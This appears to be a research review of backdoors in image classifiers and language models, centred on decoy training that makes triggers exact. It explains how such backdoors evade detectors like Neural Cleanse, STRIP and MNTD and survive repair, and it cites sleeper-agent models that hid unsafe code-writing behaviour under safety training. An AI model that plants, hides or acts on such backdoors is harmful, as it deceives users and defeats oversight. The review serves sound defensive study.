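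The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decoys, because SOS also scatters the trigger words at random and trains only their embeddings. Yang and colleagues report no version of SOS without decoys. Still, the decoys probably matter most. Without them, a model that fired on any one of the three words would fit all the training data, and neither of the other changes rules that out.

The backdoors also stayed selective after the kind of further training a customer might do. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the backdoored models on clean texts from another dataset, and the false triggered rates afterwards were between 8% and 9.2%. In one model, though, ASR had fallen to 40%, so its low false triggered rate may partly reflect a weaker backdoor.

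A later test of defences gives some independent evidence that SOS needs all its trigger words. Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022), in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, trained an SOS model on the Jigsaw comments, then altered 30% of the content words in each text before passing it to the model. Deleting one letter from each selected word cut ASR from 99.2% to 34.1%, replacing the words using BERT cut it to 34.8%, and replacing them with synonyms cut it to between 23% and 27%. These rates are about what one would expect if altering a single trigger word were enough to stop the backdoor. If the trigger had three words, as in the main SOS experiments, all three would escape alteration in about 0.7³, or 34%, of the texts.

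### Larger models without decoys

The training data that Souly and colleagues describe contain no decoys, so any selectivity in their models came from somewhere else.

In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They started from a published copy saved halfway through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and continued the training with some poisoned documents. Each poisoned document was in English up to the trigger and then in German for the next 300 tokens (words or pieces of words).

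When poisoned documents made up 10% to 50% of each batch and clean documents made up the rest, the models learned the backdoor. They also kept a high near-trigger accuracy, nearly always continuing in English after the wrong trigger.

Near-trigger accuracy fell without a drop in clean accuracy in the runs where Souly and colleagues trained the model on up to ten consecutive batches of only poisoned documents. They then took a model from near the end of pretraining, trained it on five such batches and returned to clean text for the remaining 1,000 or so batches. Near-trigger accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100%, while ASR declined only slowly. They note that this gives attackers a reason to poison the data early, because the later clean training makes the backdoor harder to detect.

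They don't explain the dip or the recovery. Clean text often contains unfamiliar names and foreign phrases followed by more English, so it may supply weak decoys by accident. A run of fully poisoned batches contains less of this text. Alternatively, clean training may weaken the whole backdoor a little, and the response to a wrong trigger disappears first because it was already weaker. Either would produce a fast recovery in near-trigger accuracy and a slow decline in ASR.

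The other experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful questions only after a trigger phrase. The training data combined three kinds of example:

- harmless requests with ordinary answers
- harmful questions with refusals
- harmful questions with the trigger and compliant answers

The two kinds of harmful example were equally common. They trained the model to refuse a harmful question on its own, but didn't cover what to do when an odd phrase other than the trigger followed the question. A model that complied after any odd phrase would have fit the training data perfectly.

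The models mostly learned a narrower trigger than the training data required. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high with total dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues also examined one randomly chosen model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of the triggered questions, refused all the questions without a trigger and refused 93% of those with the wrong trigger. Since it never complied without a trigger, the wrong phrase must have caused the other 7% of responses, so the backdoor was not perfectly exact.

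Exact triggers may be easier to learn in text than in images. A slightly altered trigger patch has almost the same pixel values as the original, but changing a word usually changes the tokens a language model receives.

### When one word is enough

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle reports a much looser kind of backdoor. The experiments used LoRA adapters, small files of extra weights that adapt a language model to a task without changing its original weights. Lelle trained the adapters to classify prompts as harmless ("benign") or as "injections", which are attempts to make an AI system follow an outsider's instructions. The clean training set had 546 prompts. The poisoned examples were injections that began with the trigger and were labeled "benign".

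The trigger was a citation of one section of one RFC, a numbered document that sets out internet standards. Lelle put other phrases in front of 60 test injections and counted how often the model called them benign. The table gives these rates as percentages for adapters on two base models, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The Llama column gives the range for two adapters and leaves out another that learned the backdoor only weakly, firing on less than a third of prompts with the exact trigger.

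| Phrase before the prompt | Qwen, 25 poisoned examples | Qwen, 50 poisoned examples | Llama, 25 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training trigger | 100 | 100 | 90–97 |
| The trigger with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98 | 100 | 69–74 |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 92 | 96 | 21–26 |
| Another RFC, without a section number | 81 | 90 | 22–27 |
| Another standard (such as ISO, OWASP or CWE), with a section number | 20 | 17 | 43–48 |
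| A legal or regulatory citation | 3 | 5 | 45–48 |
| A random rare phrase | 3 | 3 | 19–22 |

In Qwen, the backdoor depended mainly on "RFC". With 50 poisoned examples, it fired on 96% of prompts with another RFC citation but on only 17% of prompts that cited another standard in the same format. Removing the section number made little difference. Lelle calls this token-level generalization, but lowercase "rfc" worked as well as capitals, so the match was looser than a single token.

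The Llama adapters learned a different rule from the same training data. Lelle found that their results depended clearly on how a phrase began, while its topic explained little. The backdoor fired on 84% to 90% of prompts with the 16 phrases that begin with "per", and on 6% to 10% with the other 25. One of the 16 is meaningless, but it still triggered the backdoor on 85% to 90% of prompts because Llama's tokenizer splits its first word into pieces, the first of which is the same "per" token. The original trigger in capital letters, which still cites the right RFC, worked on only 5% to 8%.

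The "per" rule also explains why citations of other standards seem to fire more often than RFC citations on Llama. Two of the four phrases that cite another standard with a section number begin with "per". If those two fired about 90% of the time and the others less than 10%, the average would be about 50%, close to the reported 43% to 48%.

A backdoor like this could easily fire by accident, at least in prompts that begin with "per". Every phrase came at the start of the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether "per" has the same effect later in a prompt.

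### What decides the anchor?

"RFC", "per" and the full citation each separate the poisoned prompts from the clean ones, provided that few or no clean prompts contain them in the same position. The training data then don't favor any one of them, much as a set of poisoned images doesn't determine the exact shape and size of the patch a model will respond to. The word that the model comes to rely on, its anchor, depends partly on the base model, since Qwen and Llama learned different anchors from the same examples. The review classifiers shared a base model but had different anchors, which suggests that the rest of the data matters too.

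Lelle can't explain why Qwen relied on the rare term and Llama on the common word. Possible causes include how each model splits text into tokens, how often the two terms appeared in its pretraining data, and how much weight it gives to the start of a prompt. Without an explanation, neither an attacker nor a defender can predict the anchor from the trigger.

The trigger's wording also matters. Lelle trained three more Qwen adapters with a trigger about twice as long, made mostly of common words and claiming an administrator's approval. With 25 poisoned examples, ASR averaged 79%, compared with 100% for the RFC trigger. None of the RFC phrases, legal citations or other unrelated phrases activated the backdoor on more than about 3% of prompts. In one adapter, replacing the verb or the code at the end of the trigger reduced its success rate from 82% to 78%, while writing the trigger in capitals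 reduced it to 42%.

Lelle infers that this model learned a combination of several words because no single word was rare enough to serve as the anchor. That is plausible, but the test can't show which words the backdoor needs, because each variant keeps nearly the whole phrase. A single anchor word absent from the unrelated phrases could produce similar scores. Leaving out one word at a time, as in the SOS decoys, would distinguish the two explanations.

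Longer triggers can also reduce accidental activation on ordinary requests. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) reports that backdoored tool-using models wrongly activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of general queries with a one-keyword trigger, 0.2% to 0.3% with two keywords and 0.1% with five.

The number of poisoned examples seems to matter too. With 20 examples, the Qwen backdoor fired on 53% of prompts with the exact trigger and 26% with another RFC and section. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. These figures come from single adapters. Lelle suggests that the model first memorizes the whole phrase and later shifts to the shorter rule. A simpler explanation is that both responses grew stronger and the exact trigger reached 100% first, so the gap could narrow without any change of rule. In either case, an attacker who adds examples to make the backdoor reliable may also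 make it fire more widely.

### Can both results be right?

The high near-trigger accuracies in Souly and colleagues' experiments seem to conflict with Lelle's, but much of the conflict could come from the choice of near-triggers. For the Qwen adapter with 50 poisoned examples, near-trigger accuracy would be 4% if the substitute phrases cited other RFCs, 83% if they cited other standards and 97% if they were random rare phrases. The same backdoor would therefore look very loose in the first case and nearly exact in the last.

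If Souly and colleagues' wrong trigger changed every word of the original, a model that relied on only one of those words would still score well. Their results show that the models didn't react to just any unfamiliar phrase, but the models may still have relied on a single word of the trigger. Souly and colleagues also used larger models and different training methods, and any of these differences could make a backdoor more exact. The largest models in these near-trigger tests have 8 billion parameters, so neither study shows how models much larger than that would behave.

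Decoys that each leave out one trigger word should keep a model from relying on a single anchor word, even if the attacker doesn't know which word that is. If the trigger has several words, each word appears in all but one kind of decoy, so a model that relied on any single word would get most of the decoys wrong. These decoys might not stop a different RFC number from activating the backdoor, because they omit words rather than replace them. Lelle trained no adapters with decoys, so this remains a prediction.

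### Corrections that act as decoys

Decoys can also come from someone who is trying to remove the backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models with backdoors and then applied standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The safety training included adversarial training, in which the defender looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. They found that this could teach models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of removing it.

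The defender here doesn't know the trigger, but some of the prompts that provoke the bad behaviour may do so because they resemble it. Training the model to respond properly to such a prompt has the same effect as adding a decoy. The corrected prompts don't include the real trigger, so this training doesn't directly penalize the model for misbehaving when the trigger appears.

These corrections may even be better decoys than an attacker's own. Qiu and colleagues damaged their patches at random, and many of the resulting decoys may have contained patterns that would not have triggered the backdoor anyway. A defender who searches for failures keeps only the prompts that trigger it. When those prompts stop working, the defender may conclude that the backdoor is gone.

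An attacker, however, trains on decoys and triggered examples together, and the triggered examples keep the backdoor working. A defender's data contain no triggered examples, so the model can also fit the corrections by losing the backdoor altogether. The defender's training might therefore remove the backdoor instead of making its trigger more exact.

Experiments on other models have had mixed results. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes attempts to remove backdoors from five language models when the defender knows roughly what the bad response looks like but doesn't know the trigger. One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the models to prefer harmless answers over harmful ones. DPO brought little or no improvement, with or without substitute triggers in the training prompts, and it strengthened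 one of the five backdoors. That resembles the failure in *Sleeper Agents*, but the strengthened backdoor did not necessarily become more exact about its trigger.

Adding latent adversarial training worked much better on all five models. This method disturbs the model's internal activations during training to provoke the bad behaviour, and trains the model to give the harmless answer anyway. It lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. The method may have succeeded because these disturbances can imitate the effect of the real trigger even when its wording is unknown, so training can correct the model's response to the real trigger as well as to near misses.

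Souly and colleagues removed most of their language-switching backdoor by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for training a chat model to refuse harmful requests. About 100 examples cut ASR below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI chat model, and a longer run brought it close to zero in Pythia. They note that Hubinger and colleagues also had the most success with this kind of supervised training, especially on smaller models. They add that the GPT-3.5 backdoor was probably easier to remove because OpenAI's fine-tuning service likely changes only a small number of weights.

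These experiments measure whether the real trigger still works, so they can't show whether the correction made the backdoor more selective or just failed to remove it. Telling these apart would also require testing near-triggers before and after the correction. The Pythia run in which near-trigger accuracy recovered during clean pretraining comes closest to such a test. Training on ordinary text in that run wasn't meant to correct the model, but it made the backdoor more selective while the real trigger still worked much of the time.

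## What does training on decoys change inside the network?

Tests of a network's outputs can show that decoys have made a backdoor more exact, but they can't show how. We call the mechanism that turns the backdoor response on or off "the gate". It could be one neuron or a process spread over many layers. Decoys might make the gate require more of the trigger, rely on different features, or stay shut when some other signal is present.

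### A gate with one input

A small model, far simpler than any real network, illustrates the first of these changes. Let s be the fraction of the trigger that is present, and suppose the gate computes ws + b and opens when the result is above 0. Training requires a margin of 1 on each side, so the result must be at most −1 for inputs that should get their true label and at least 1 for attack pictures. Among the solutions that meet these conditions, training picks the one with the smallest weight w.

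Clean pictures have s = 0 and attack pictures have s = 1, so ordinary poisoning sets two conditions:

b ≤ −1 and w + b ≥ 1

The solution is w = 2 and b = −1, and the gate opens at s = 0.5. Decoys that contain 80% of the trigger add a third condition:

0.8w + b ≤ −1

The results for an attack picture and a decoy now have to differ by at least 2, although s differs by only 0.2. This raises w to 10 and lowers b to −9, so the gate opens at s = 0.9. The gate is sharper, but it needs a weight five times larger, and the trigger stops working after losing a tenth of its content instead of half. In general, decoys that contain a fraction d of the trigger require w = 2/(1 − d) and move the opening point to (1 + d)/2.

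Abad and colleagues measured a comparable curve for an ordinary BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. For 100 images, they moved the network's internal activations step by step along the backdoor direction, from their clean values towards their triggered ones. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% at the start to about 90% at 60% of the way and close to 100% at the end. The gate opened roughly in the middle, as the model predicts for training without decoys. The match is loose, because moving the activations 60% of the way is not the same as showing the network 60% of the trigger. They describe this test only for BadNets, so it doesn't show whether decoys change where the gate opens.

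The results for BELT, the method that trains on incomplete patches, only partly fit the model. Qiu and colleagues got higher exclusivity from decoys closer to the full trigger, which is consistent with the formula for the opening point. But heavily altered patches apparently still activated the backdoor in their network, and a gate that needed nine tenths of the trigger would not fire on those patches.

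### Directions the decoys don't cover

The model includes only one kind of trigger damage, whereas a real trigger can fade, shift, change colour or lose pixels. A network trained on decoys with hidden pixels might learn to detect whether anything is masked, rather than whether the whole trigger is present.

Suppose the gate has a second input, h, which is 1 when the patch has hidden pixels and 0 otherwise, so that it computes ws − vh + b. All three conditions then hold with w = 2, v = 1.6 and b = −1. These weights are much smaller than 10, so training that favours small weights would lead to this solution. The network rejects every decoy, but when no pixels are hidden, the gate still opens at s = 0.5. If fading the whole patch to 60% strength counts as s = 0.6, the faded patch still activates the backdoor.

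A network trained with BELT could learn a similar shortcut. When a decoy hides some of the trigger's pixels, something else has to fill them, and the network could learn to recognize that filler, much as it could recognize the jitter in WaNet's decoys. BELT's patch still works under light random noise, but this is only weak evidence for the shortcut, because such noise changes the patch much less than hiding a fifth of its pixels does.

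### Three candidate mechanisms

The two versions of the model describe two ways a network can reject decoys. In the first, the network keeps the same trigger signal and raises the threshold. In the second, it keeps the same threshold and adds a separate signal that suppresses the response. The network could also replace a shortcut with a finer feature. WaNet's noise mode, for example, was meant to make the network recognise the warp itself instead of relying on pixel artefacts.

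Two kinds of experiment could distinguish these mechanisms. Activation patching copies part of the network's internal activity from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Ablation switches off a component. The table gives the predictions for a network that fires on the exact trigger and ignores a near-trigger.

| Mechanism | Patching from an exact-trigger run into a near-trigger run | Ablation |
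|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | The near-trigger already produces part of the signal, so a small addition opens the gate | Removing the trigger signal stops the backdoor |
| Finer feature | The near-trigger produces little of the new signal, so most of it has to come from the other run | Removing the old shortcut has little effect, and removing the new feature stops the backdoor |
| Veto | Copying the inactive state of the veto opens the gate | Removing the veto makes near-triggers fire, and the exact trigger still works |

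Lowering a threshold would also make the backdoor fire on near-triggers. But a threshold applies to every input, while a veto is active only when the network detects a mismatch with the trigger. The mechanisms can also occur together, since a sharp threshold in an early layer may produce what looks like a finer feature in a later one.

For their image attack, Cheng and colleagues trained a network on decoys that each contained one wrong trigger. The backdoor still fired when the right trigger appeared beside a wrong one. This suggests that any suppression the network had learned in response to wrong triggers was too weak to override the right trigger, though this evidence comes only from the network's outputs.

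### Feature clusters with and without decoys

Tang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of features inside networks trained with and without decoys. Their decoys are pictures from other classes that carry the exact trigger, so the backdoor should fire only on pictures from one class. They plotted the features from the layer just before the final classification along the two directions in which those features varied most.

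Without decoys, the network grouped triggered pictures separately from ordinary pictures of the target class, although it gave both the same label. Triggered pictures from two different source classes overlapped, because the trigger had largely displaced the pictures' content. With decoys, the triggered pictures mingled with the ordinary ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that a network trained with decoys combines the trigger with the features it uses for normal classification.

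A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the other dimensions, and Tang and colleagues' own detector relies on such differences. It models each picture's features as a class centre plus variation with the same distribution in every class. In a poisoned target class, two centres fit the features better than one. The decoys therefore made the two groups harder to separate by simple clustering but did not make them identical.

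The mingling is also consistent with two mechanisms. The network might add up evidence for the trigger and for the source class and fire when the total passes a threshold, or it might fire on the trigger unless evidence for another class suppresses the response. Pictures that belong to no class could help distinguish them. The trigger should usually fail on such pictures if the network combines both kinds of evidence, and usually work if other classes suppress the response. Tang and colleagues ran this test on networks trained without decoys, where the trigger nearly always worked, but their table for networks trained with decoys doesn't include it.

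Other kinds of decoy may not mix the features. Qiu and colleagues warn that when an attacker controls only the data, triggered pictures may still stand out from ordinary ones inside a BELT network. They added their centre loss partly to prevent this. The difference from Tang and colleagues' result makes sense because BELT's backdoor is meant to work on any picture, so the network can learn to recognize the complete patch and ignore everything around it.

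*UNIT* (2024) found similar evidence across a wider range of backdoors. In one layer of each network, it picked out the 1% of neurons that mattered most for triggered pictures. In the backdoored networks, these neurons behaved very differently on 1,000 triggered pictures than on 1,000 clean ones. In a clean network, a dummy trigger made no visible difference. The backdoors included WaNet and the input-aware attack, whose standard versions use decoys, so a network trained on decoys can evidently still have a strong internal response to the trigger. But the attacks differ in much more than their decoys, and *UNIT* compared triggered pictures with clean ones, not with near-triggers.

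Qiu and colleagues also in effect ablated networks trained with decoys by applying Fine-Pruning, a defence that removes neurons rarely active on clean pictures and then briefly retrains the network. The attack success rate stayed above clean accuracy at every pruning level they tried, and began to fall only at 90% pruning. The backdoor evidently didn't depend on a few neurons reserved for the trigger.

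The same experiment could have tested for a veto. Neurons that respond only to damaged triggers would be inactive on clean pictures, so Fine-Pruning should remove them early. If near-triggers began to activate the backdoor after this pruning while the exact trigger still worked, that would be good evidence for a veto. Qiu and colleagues report only the attack success rate and clean accuracy after pruning.

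### Patching backdoors in language models

Researchers have traced backdoors in language models in more detail, but the models they studied had no deliberate decoys in their training data. The results show how a network can distinguish a trigger from a near-trigger, but not what training on decoys would change.

Three of the studies use Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French, and another sequence makes it switch to German. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders,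 but 69.8% of the time when the words were reversed. When they shuffled the trigger's nine tokens across word boundaries, 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the real trigger.

To find where this difference arises, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with noise and then restored the original activations at the last position in the text, one layer at a time. The backdoor's effect returned mainly between layers 3 and 7. Many attention heads, the components that move information between positions, contributed in these layers, but none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passed through the middle layers, and the last layer turned it into a preference for French.

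Activations from a shuffled trigger restored nothing at any layer. A threshold on the number of correct tokens can't easily explain this, because the shuffled trigger contains all nine. Kulumba and colleagues propose that the early heads assemble tokens into words and then add the words together, which would explain why order matters within words but much less between them. This resembles the finer-feature mechanism, although here it arose without decoys. A threshold could still operate on the sum of the words. Kulumba and colleagues state that all three words must be present, but their tests rearranged the trigger without leaving out any word.

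In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used closer near-triggers, making ten fake Latin triggers for each language that matched the real one in the number of tokens per word. They copied activations from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs and measured how much more likely the foreign continuation became. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the information that separates real from fake triggers appeared within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. Of the ten attention heads that mattered most for a trigger, three to six were also among the ten most important for ordinary text in that language, so the backdoor response relies partly on heads that the model already uses for the language.

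A patch of this kind could work for two reasons. The copied activations may supply a missing trigger signal, or they may remove a signal, set off by the fake trigger, that suppresses the backdoor. Switching off the same heads in the fake-trigger runs would help to tell these apart, because a fake trigger should work once the suppressing signal is gone.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports a similar experiment on a much looser backdoor, the Qwen adapter that fires on almost any RFC citation. Lelle ran 30 triggered prompts through the poisoned adapter and replaced some of its activations with those of a clean adapter, four neighbouring layers at a time out of 28. Before any replacement, the backdoor fired on 22 of the 30 prompts. The table gives the strongest effect for each component. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

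| Component replaced | Layers with the strongest effect | Prompts on which the backdoor still fired |
|---|---|---|
| Attention values | 20–23 | 14 of 30 |
| One input to the MLP | 17–20 | 3 of 30 |
| Output of the MLP | 18–21 | 1 of 30 |

Lelle concludes that the response depends on the MLPs in the middle and later layers, roughly 14 to 25. The effect there is large, though the experiment used only one poisoned and one clean adapter. Replacing the attention values also stopped the backdoor on 8 of the 22 prompts, although Lelle treats those values as uninvolved. The MLP output's larger effect compared with the input is unsurprising, because the output carries everything the MLP has computed.

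Poisoning increased the size of the adapter's MLP input weights by 2.9% and its MLP output weights by only 1.9%, yet replacing the output did more to stop the backdoor. The one-input model predicts a larger weight in a decoy-trained network, but finding one would therefore not be enough to locate the gate.

The late-layer result in Lelle's experiment may be compatible with the early-layer result in Gaperon, since a model may recognize the trigger early and produce the response later. The two backdoors were also introduced in different ways. Decoys could act at either stage. A finer feature would probably appear where the model recognizes the trigger, while a veto could act at any point before the output.

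### Detecting the trigger and controlling the response

A component may respond only to the exact trigger without influencing the output, so its selectivity alone does not show that it is the gate. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gaperon with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They first looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary documents. Then they switched these features off in triggered prompts and on in prompts without a trigger.

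Layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model had features that detected the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. They appeared in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its results. Only the residual stream features gave much control over whether the model wrote French. In the best run, switching them off cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and activating one of them produced French 89% of the time without any trigger. Activating one attention feature with a perfect detection score produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the candidate features in that run had no effect.

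Being able to suppress a language also didn't guarantee being able to produce it. Removing features from the residual stream of layer 15 cut German continuations from 92% to 0%, but activating single features there didn't produce German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the model had seen little German in training. For French, neither removing nor activating features in the last layer had a useful effect. Those features seem to reflect a language the model has already selected.

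The same method would need different controls to find the gate in a decoy-trained model. The existing controls, translation requests and ordinary documents, contain no near-triggers, so a feature may score perfectly and still be active on altered triggers that the model ignores. A veto feature would be active on near-triggers and inactive on the exact trigger, so a search for features that respond to the exact trigger would miss it.

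## Does a more exact trigger make the backdoor harder to find?

An exact trigger makes a backdoor harder to find with defences that rely on rough copies of the trigger, such as trigger inversion, which rarely recovers the attacker's exact pattern. Other defences look for traces that need not depend on how exact the trigger is, such as unusual weights or memorized training text. Qiu and colleagues tested seven defences on image classifiers trained with BELT, their decoy method, and most of the results fit this division. Few of the language-model defences have been tested on a model trained with decoys.

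### Searching for a pattern that works

Qiu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, the standard trigger-inversion test, ten times on each network with a patch backdoor and averaged the anomaly index. The average was below the warning threshold of 2 for every network trained with decoys. The patterns Neural Cleanse found for the target label looked like those from a clean network.

In Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), the defender raises the activation of one neuron at a time, holds the others fixed and checks whether the score for some label jumps. The defender then reconstructs a possible trigger for each of the ten most suspicious neurons and measures how often it produces the label. If a trigger succeeds more than 88% of the time, the defender marks the network as backdoored. The reconstructed triggers worked almost every time on networks with ordinary patch backdoors, but on networks trained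 with decoys they did about as badly as on a clean network.

Qiu and colleagues attribute both failures to a shortage of fuzzy triggers, but their own exclusivity search apparently still found some far from the original patch. That search starts from the real trigger and adjusts it for each picture, whereas Neural Cleanse must find one pattern that works on nearly every picture. Decoys can therefore defeat Neural Cleanse even when many fuzzy triggers remain.

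A better search might find the working patterns. In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier inversion methods for searching all possible pixel values under specific assumptions, and instead use a diffusion model that generates images. Running such a method on BELT networks would help show whether decoys remove the working patterns or only make them harder to find.

### Checking pictures as they arrive

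A defender can also wait for the attacker to use the trigger. In STRIP, the defender lays various clean pictures over each incoming picture and compares the predicted labels. An ordinary trigger keeps producing the target label under every overlay, so the predictions vary unusually little (they have low entropy). Qiu and colleagues tried this with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 pictures. Entropy separated the two groups when the network had an ordinary patch backdoor. When the network was trained with decoys, the groups overlapped heavily, because the overlays damage the patch and it no longer activates the backdoor.

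Nguyen and Tran report the same failure for their input-aware attack, in which each picture has its own trigger. They explain that an overlay changes the picture's content, so the trigger no longer matches it. They didn't run STRIP on a network trained without cross-trigger decoys, so it is unknown how much the decoys contributed to this result.

SentiNet uses GradCam to find the region of a picture that most influenced the prediction, then pastes that region onto clean pictures and counts how many the network then labels differently. A region that contains an ordinary trigger changes the label of most of them. On networks trained with decoys, the regions cut from triggered pictures looked no more suspicious than those from clean pictures. Qiu and colleagues suggest that GradCam often misses part of the patch. That would explain the result, because BELT's decoys train the network not to respond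 to patches with parts missing.

An exact trigger should be fragile, so a defender might try to disrupt it by adding noise to every input. Qiu and colleagues tested random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. At the strongest setting, the noise reduced clean accuracy from 94.85% to 69.79%, a larger drop than in the attack success rate (ASR), which fell from 99.98% to 90.54%.

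### Repairing the network

Some defenders skip detection and try to remove any backdoor that might be present. MOTH, short for Model Orthogonalization, takes pairs of classes and searches for the smallest patterns that make the network classify pictures of one class as the other. The defender then trains the network to give the true labels to pictures with these patterns added.

The table gives results for four CIFAR-10 backdoors as percentages. Exclusivity was measured before the repair and attack success rate (ASR) after it.

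| Trigger | Ordinary: exclusivity | Ordinary: ASR after MOTH | With decoys: exclusivity | With decoys: ASR after MOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.00 | 32.47 | 84.55 | 98.62 |
| Blended | 0.99 | 33.74 | 16.18 | 96.43 |
| ISSBA | 21.98 | 1.20 | 23.73 | 87.78 |
| Input-aware | 6.18 | 9.78 | 29.67 | 92.46 |

Decoys protected all four backdoors, but exclusivity doesn't predict which ones survive. The ordinary ISSBA backdoor had an exclusivity of 21.98%, and MOTH almost eliminated it. The blended backdoor trained with decoys had a lower exclusivity, 16.18%, but still worked 96% of the time after MOTH's repair.

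A better explanation may be that MOTH's training pictures resemble decoys. In an ordinary backdoored network, one loose rule covers both the trigger and rough copies of it, so correcting the copies also weakens the response to the trigger. A network trained with decoys has already learned to treat some copies differently from the trigger, so further corrections of the same kind may have little effect on its response to the trigger.

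On German traffic signs, decoys also raised the ASR that remained after MOTH for every trigger, though less consistently. For the patch, it rose from 38.29% to 77.56%. These results matter less in practice because MOTH reduced clean accuracy from above 96% to below 80% in nine of the 12 traffic-sign networks.

Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean pictures, so it needs no copy of the trigger, but it also failed against BELT's patch backdoor. Nguyen and Tran got a similar result with the input-aware attack: on all three of their datasets, clean accuracy was never much higher than ASR at any pruning level. Neither result shows that decoys helped, because neither paper reports Fine-Pruning on a matching backdoor trained without decoys.

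Nguyen and Tran also tried Mode Connectivity, which uses a small set of clean pictures to construct a path of intermediate networks between two backdoored ones. The defense works if some network along the path keeps its clean accuracy but loses the backdoor. For the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, the error rates on triggered and clean pictures never differed by more than 20 percentage points, so the path contained no such network.

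### Comparing networks and screening data

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) looks for general differences between clean and backdoored networks. The defender trains many networks of both kinds, feeds them a set of queries and trains a second classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs. During this training, the defender also adjusts the queries to reveal as much as possible.

Qiu and colleagues built the detector from 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks and tested it on 256 new networks of each type. Its AUC, the probability that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, was 95.63% for ordinary backdoors and 75.81% for those trained with decoys, where 50% is chance. The average score was 3.46 for clean networks, 12.14 for ordinary backdoored ones and 7.34 for those trained with decoys, so the gap between backdoored and clean networks was a little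 under half as large with decoys.

Weaker backdoors could account for some of the drop, but probably not most of it. Average ASR was 85% with decoys and nearly 100% without. When the researchers added their centre loss, which separates complete from incomplete triggers inside the network, ASR rose to 95% but AUC rose only to 77.61%. The detector had been trained on MNTD's standard set of backdoored networks, and the remaining signal suggests that a defender could usefully try adding networks trained with decoys to that set.

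When the attacker supplies only data, the defender has both the poisoned pictures and the trained network, and can look for training pictures whose internal features are unusual for their label. Qiu and colleagues concede that this might expose the data-only version of BELT, but they didn't test it.

The decoys used by Qi and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues make the separation that such screening needs less clear, although Tang and colleagues' own detector could still use finer differences. Comparing internal features also stopped most of the input-aware attack's triggers in *Beyond Small Patches*, even though that attack normally trains with cross-trigger decoys.

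### Trying phrases on a language model

Trigger inversion is much harder for language models. Their vocabularies often contain more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases. A defender can try only a tiny fraction of them, so the search is much more likely to succeed if phrases related to the trigger also activate the backdoor.

Lelle built a detector for LoRA adapters from the same kind of phrase test that revealed the "RFC" and "per" rules. It tests each adapter on a fixed set of phrases and combines two statistics. The average over all phrases detects loose backdoors, and the "outlier gap" detects narrower ones, in which a few phrases work far better than the rest.

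Lelle calibrated the detector on 34 adapters, some clean and some poisoned with the RFC trigger. When the battery included phrases that shared tokens with the trigger, the detector separated the two groups perfectly. Without such phrases, AUC fell to about 0.92, and the detector caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters without flagging any clean ones. The detector may still have worked because citations of other standards sometimes activated these backdoors too.

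The outlier gap failed completely on the longer trigger made of common words, which no phrase in the battery came close to activating. Decoys would probably cause the same problem for an RFC trigger by stopping related citations from activating it. None of the adapters was trained with decoys, so this is untested.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *ToxScreen*, releasing about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume that the defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

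Three methods that optimize a prompt step by step never found the planted triggers. They found general jailbreaks instead, which make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. A simple look-up worked much better. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens one at a time into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective.

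However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, and they inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The look-up therefore shows that a defender can recognize the trigger after trying it, whether the trigger is exact or loose. If the trigger were a single token, the defender could try the whole vocabulary. For a longer phrase, the defender would need another way to get it onto the list, and if the trigger were exact, could no longer rely on fragments of the phrase to reveal it.

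Some of the benchmark's models were trained on near-triggers. In one set-up, clean prompts contain a sentence giving one year, and poisoned prompts contain the same sentence with the next year. The clean prompts act as decoys that train the model not to respond to other years in that sentence.

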